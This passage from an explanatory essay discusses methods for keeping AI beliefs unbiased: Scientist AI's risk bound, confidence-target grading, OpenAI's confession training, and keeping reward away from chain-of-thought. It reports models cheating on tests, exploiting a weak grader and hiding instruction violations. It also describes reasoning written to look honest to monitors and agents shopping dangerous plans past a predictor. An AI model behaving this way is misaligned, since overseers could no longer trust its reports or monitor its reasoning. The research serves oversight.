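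Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of some serious harm too far despite the safeguards. The chance is at most R × C, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar scores on the training objective, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release, describes the chance as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. But according to the paper, nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice, and the proof assumes that C has a limit.

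Bengio and colleagues suggest why R should be tiny by imagining a mental-health chatbot that does severe harm only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 of its replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1 per cent chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000. They note that the theorem does not assume independence. Wishful thinking, however, would make the errors occur together. In exponential tilting, for example, the same θ distorts every credence, so one bias could produce all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in the training would favour such a bias, but they admit that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors tend to go with changes that hardly affect the training score.

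The paper reports no trained system or experiments, and it guarantees accuracy only in the limit of infinite data and computing power. It also acknowledges that part of the network might contain beliefs the system never puts into words. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger arrangement that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

If the design works as intended, the predictor has no desires that could bias how it weighs evidence or give it a reason to adopt a belief at will. It also has no incentive to make its forecasts come true. It reports probabilities, and the people and software that use them decide how much evidence is enough. But users and agents still choose which questions to ask, and they can become overconfident by picking the option that looks best. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves one dangerous plan in a hundred, at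 random. An agent that submits a hundred different dangerous plans has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved.

### Grading that rewards stated uncertainty

Developers could apply another proposal to existing language models. To stop benchmarks from rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues suggest in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the instructions should state a confidence target and that graders should penalise wrong answers accordingly. If a right answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0, the penalty that matches a target of t is t ÷ (1 − t). At a target of 0.75, a wrong answer therefore costs 3. A model whose credence in its best answer is p can expect

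p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

from giving that answer. This is positive only if p is above 0.75, so below that the model does better to abstain. The reasoning is the same as in James's trade-off between gaining truth and avoiding error, except that the grader sets the cost of error and announces it beforehand.

A model with a credence of 0.6 that a ship is sound should answer at a confidence target of 0.5, where an error loses one point, and abstain at 0.75. At every target, the best policy is to answer when the credence is above the target and abstain when it is below. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and leave open whether existing models have it. They want to add confidence targets to established benchmarks, because a specialised test of uncertainty does little to change incentives if the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

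This kind of grading also lets researchers run a limited version of the independence test. The target changes the penalty for a wrong answer, so it should affect whether the model answers but not how confident it is. If a model answers a question at a target of 0.9 but abstains at 0.75, no single credence can explain both choices. If it answers at every target up to 0.6 and abstains above that, its credence is about 0.6. If graders spread the targets evenly between 0 and 1 and multiply each score by 1 − t, the model has the same incentives as under Brier's rule.

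Confidence targets make the required standard of evidence explicit, so a model cannot gain by lowering it for answers it has some other reason to give. They also remove any reward for adopting a belief at will, and they penalise weighing evidence in a slanted way. But these effects depend on graders knowing the right answers. If graders mark a flattering falsehood as correct, a model that gives the true answer receives the penalty of 3. The targets have no effect on what a model chooses to investigate or on forecasts that influence their own outcomes. They would reduce overconfidence about the best-looking of many options only if graders tested models on choices of that kind.

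### Confessions

A model that earns reward for pleasing answers may have information that it doesn't report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately. After answering, the model is prompted for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions anything it was uncertain about. A separate reward model scores only the confession, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test therefore keeps the reward it earned by cheating and gets an additional reward for admitting it.

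OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. The probability that the model would break its instructions and not confess averaged 4.4 per cent. If it broke them half the time, it would have failed to report about one violation in eleven.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader. The model learned to exploit it, so its answers scored higher while becoming less accurate. Its confessions became more accurate, although the same weak grader scored them. OpenAI thinks this happens because giving a true account supported by evidence is usually easier than inventing a false one that convinces a grader. If so, the method may fail on questions where a false account is easier to support. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and its experiments used relatively little data and computing power.

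Confessions help when a model knowingly misstates what it believes, like a dishonest salesman, but much less when it sincerely holds a distorted belief, like Clifford's shipowner. If reward had changed a model's credence from 0.6 to 0.9, an honest confession would report 0.9. OpenAI found a similar limit. Almost all the violations that confessions missed occurred when the model was confused by its instructions or had not noticed its mistake. The method therefore blocks none of the six routes from desire to belief, but it could expose some effects of the choice of what to investigate, for instance if a model admitted skipping a required inspection.

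### Keeping reward away from written reasoning

Developers can also hide a model's chain of thought from graders. If graders penalised reasoning that looked dishonest, a model could avoid the penalty by writing reasoning that looked honest, without behaving any better. OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* explains that the company avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning so that people can keep monitoring it for misbehaviour.

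The company nevertheless discovered that, during some training, automated graders had seen the reasoning of models it later released. It fixed the affected parts of the process and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. But the accidental grading was limited, so the result gives little reason to think that grading the reasoning more extensively would be harmless.

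Reward can shape a model's reasoning even if graders never see it, as happened in Howe and Carroll's experiment, so hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't block any of the six routes either. But hiding the reasoning may preserve a record in which people can see that a model looked for evidence on only one side, or dismissed doubts as the shipowner did.

### Whether training corrects false beliefs anyway

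Some AI researchers argue that developers will get accurate beliefs without aiming for them, because a system with false beliefs makes bad predictions and plans. Training that rewards success should correct those beliefs. Reasoning errors also tend to cause failures in many subjects at once, which gives training many opportunities to remove them. On this view, training is less likely to correct bad goals, because a system that doesn't care about people can predict the movements of the planets as well as one that does.

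Critics reply that training corrects whatever the developers choose to penalise. If half the training examples test whether a system behaves well, bad behaviour will reduce its reward as much as false beliefs do. Defenders answer that a system with the wrong goal might behave well only because it expects this to serve its goal, and it would receive the same reward as a system with the right one. This is a fair point about goals, but training similarly corrects a false belief only if the belief leads to less reward.

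Wishful thinking would often lower an AI system's reward. In the original example, a shipowner whose optimism leads him to skip the overhaul loses 40 per voyage on average instead of 20. An AI system that managed thousands of such voyages would earn more reward if it became less optimistic.

The pressure to correct a false belief disappears when the belief still leads to the right decision. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.85, an owner with a credence of 0.95 correctly skips the overhaul, and nothing corrects him. An owner who is too pessimistic may overhaul every ship and never learn which would have arrived anyway. Owners also get little correction when disasters are rare. If a ship has a one in a thousand chance of sinking on each voyage, it has a 90 per cent chance of completing a hundred voyages safely.

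Errors can also cancel out. Hale and Marsh made the same bets, although Hale had a credence of 0.6 and Marsh 0.8, because they valued money differently in the event of a wreck. If the evidence supported 0.6, training that rewarded only good bets would not favor a system like Hale over one like Marsh. Marsh's false belief would lead to bad bets only if it were later combined with different values.

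Developers cannot check the answers to other questions during training, such as whether a policy will prevent a war in fifty years, or how a patient would have done on a different drug. For these questions they have to rely on people's judgments, and graders who reward agreement can make a model sycophantic instead of accurate. Careful reasoning learned on questions with known answers might carry over, but a system might also learn to reason differently when nobody can check the result. People learn from their mistakes too, yet Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking in a task as simple as judging which way a pattern tilted.

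### Whether full independence is possible

No real system has time to work out everything its evidence implies, and its goals may determine what it works out. Suppose two systems have the same survey of a ship, with thousands of measurements. One cares about arriving on time and may study the measurements relevant to the ship's speed, while the other cares about the passengers and may study the ones that show corrosion. They may then reach different credences that the hull is sound. If so, they would fail the independence test even though neither slanted the evidence it considered.

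Scientist AI has no goals of its own, but what people care about still affects what it knows. Bengio and colleagues include a component that selects which explanations to consider for each question, because considering all of them would take too long. They also require training to give enough weight to questions about the harms that the designers want to prevent. The predictor will therefore probably be more accurate about those harms than about subjects that interest nobody.

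To make this influence less worrying, the design requires the choice of training questions to treat interchangeable outcomes alike. Designers may therefore focus the predictor's training on whether a plan is harmful, but they may not steer it towards the answer that the plan is safe. A more realistic version of the independence test would likewise let goals affect which questions a system works on, as long as they did not push its answers in a particular direction.

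Researchers could check this by comparing averages. Suppose 60 per cent of the ships in a large fleet are sound. A system that ignores corrosion might give every ship a credence of 0.6, while one that studies it might give half the ships 0.9 and the other half 0.3. Their credences differ for every ship, but the average is 0.6 in each case, and both systems may be perfectly calibrated. If a system's credences averaged 0.7, and that average changed when researchers changed its goal, the goal would have biased it. This could happen if the system rechecked only the measurements that suggested a ship was unsound, as the merchant rechecked only the entries that cost him money, and trusted all its measurements equally.

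Averages don't help with a single question, such as whether a new type of hull will survive a kind of storm no ship has yet encountered. If two systems with different goals disagree about it, researchers could give both more time to study the same evidence. The disagreement should shrink if it arose because each system had done only part of the analysis, but persist if their goals had biased how they weighed the evidence.
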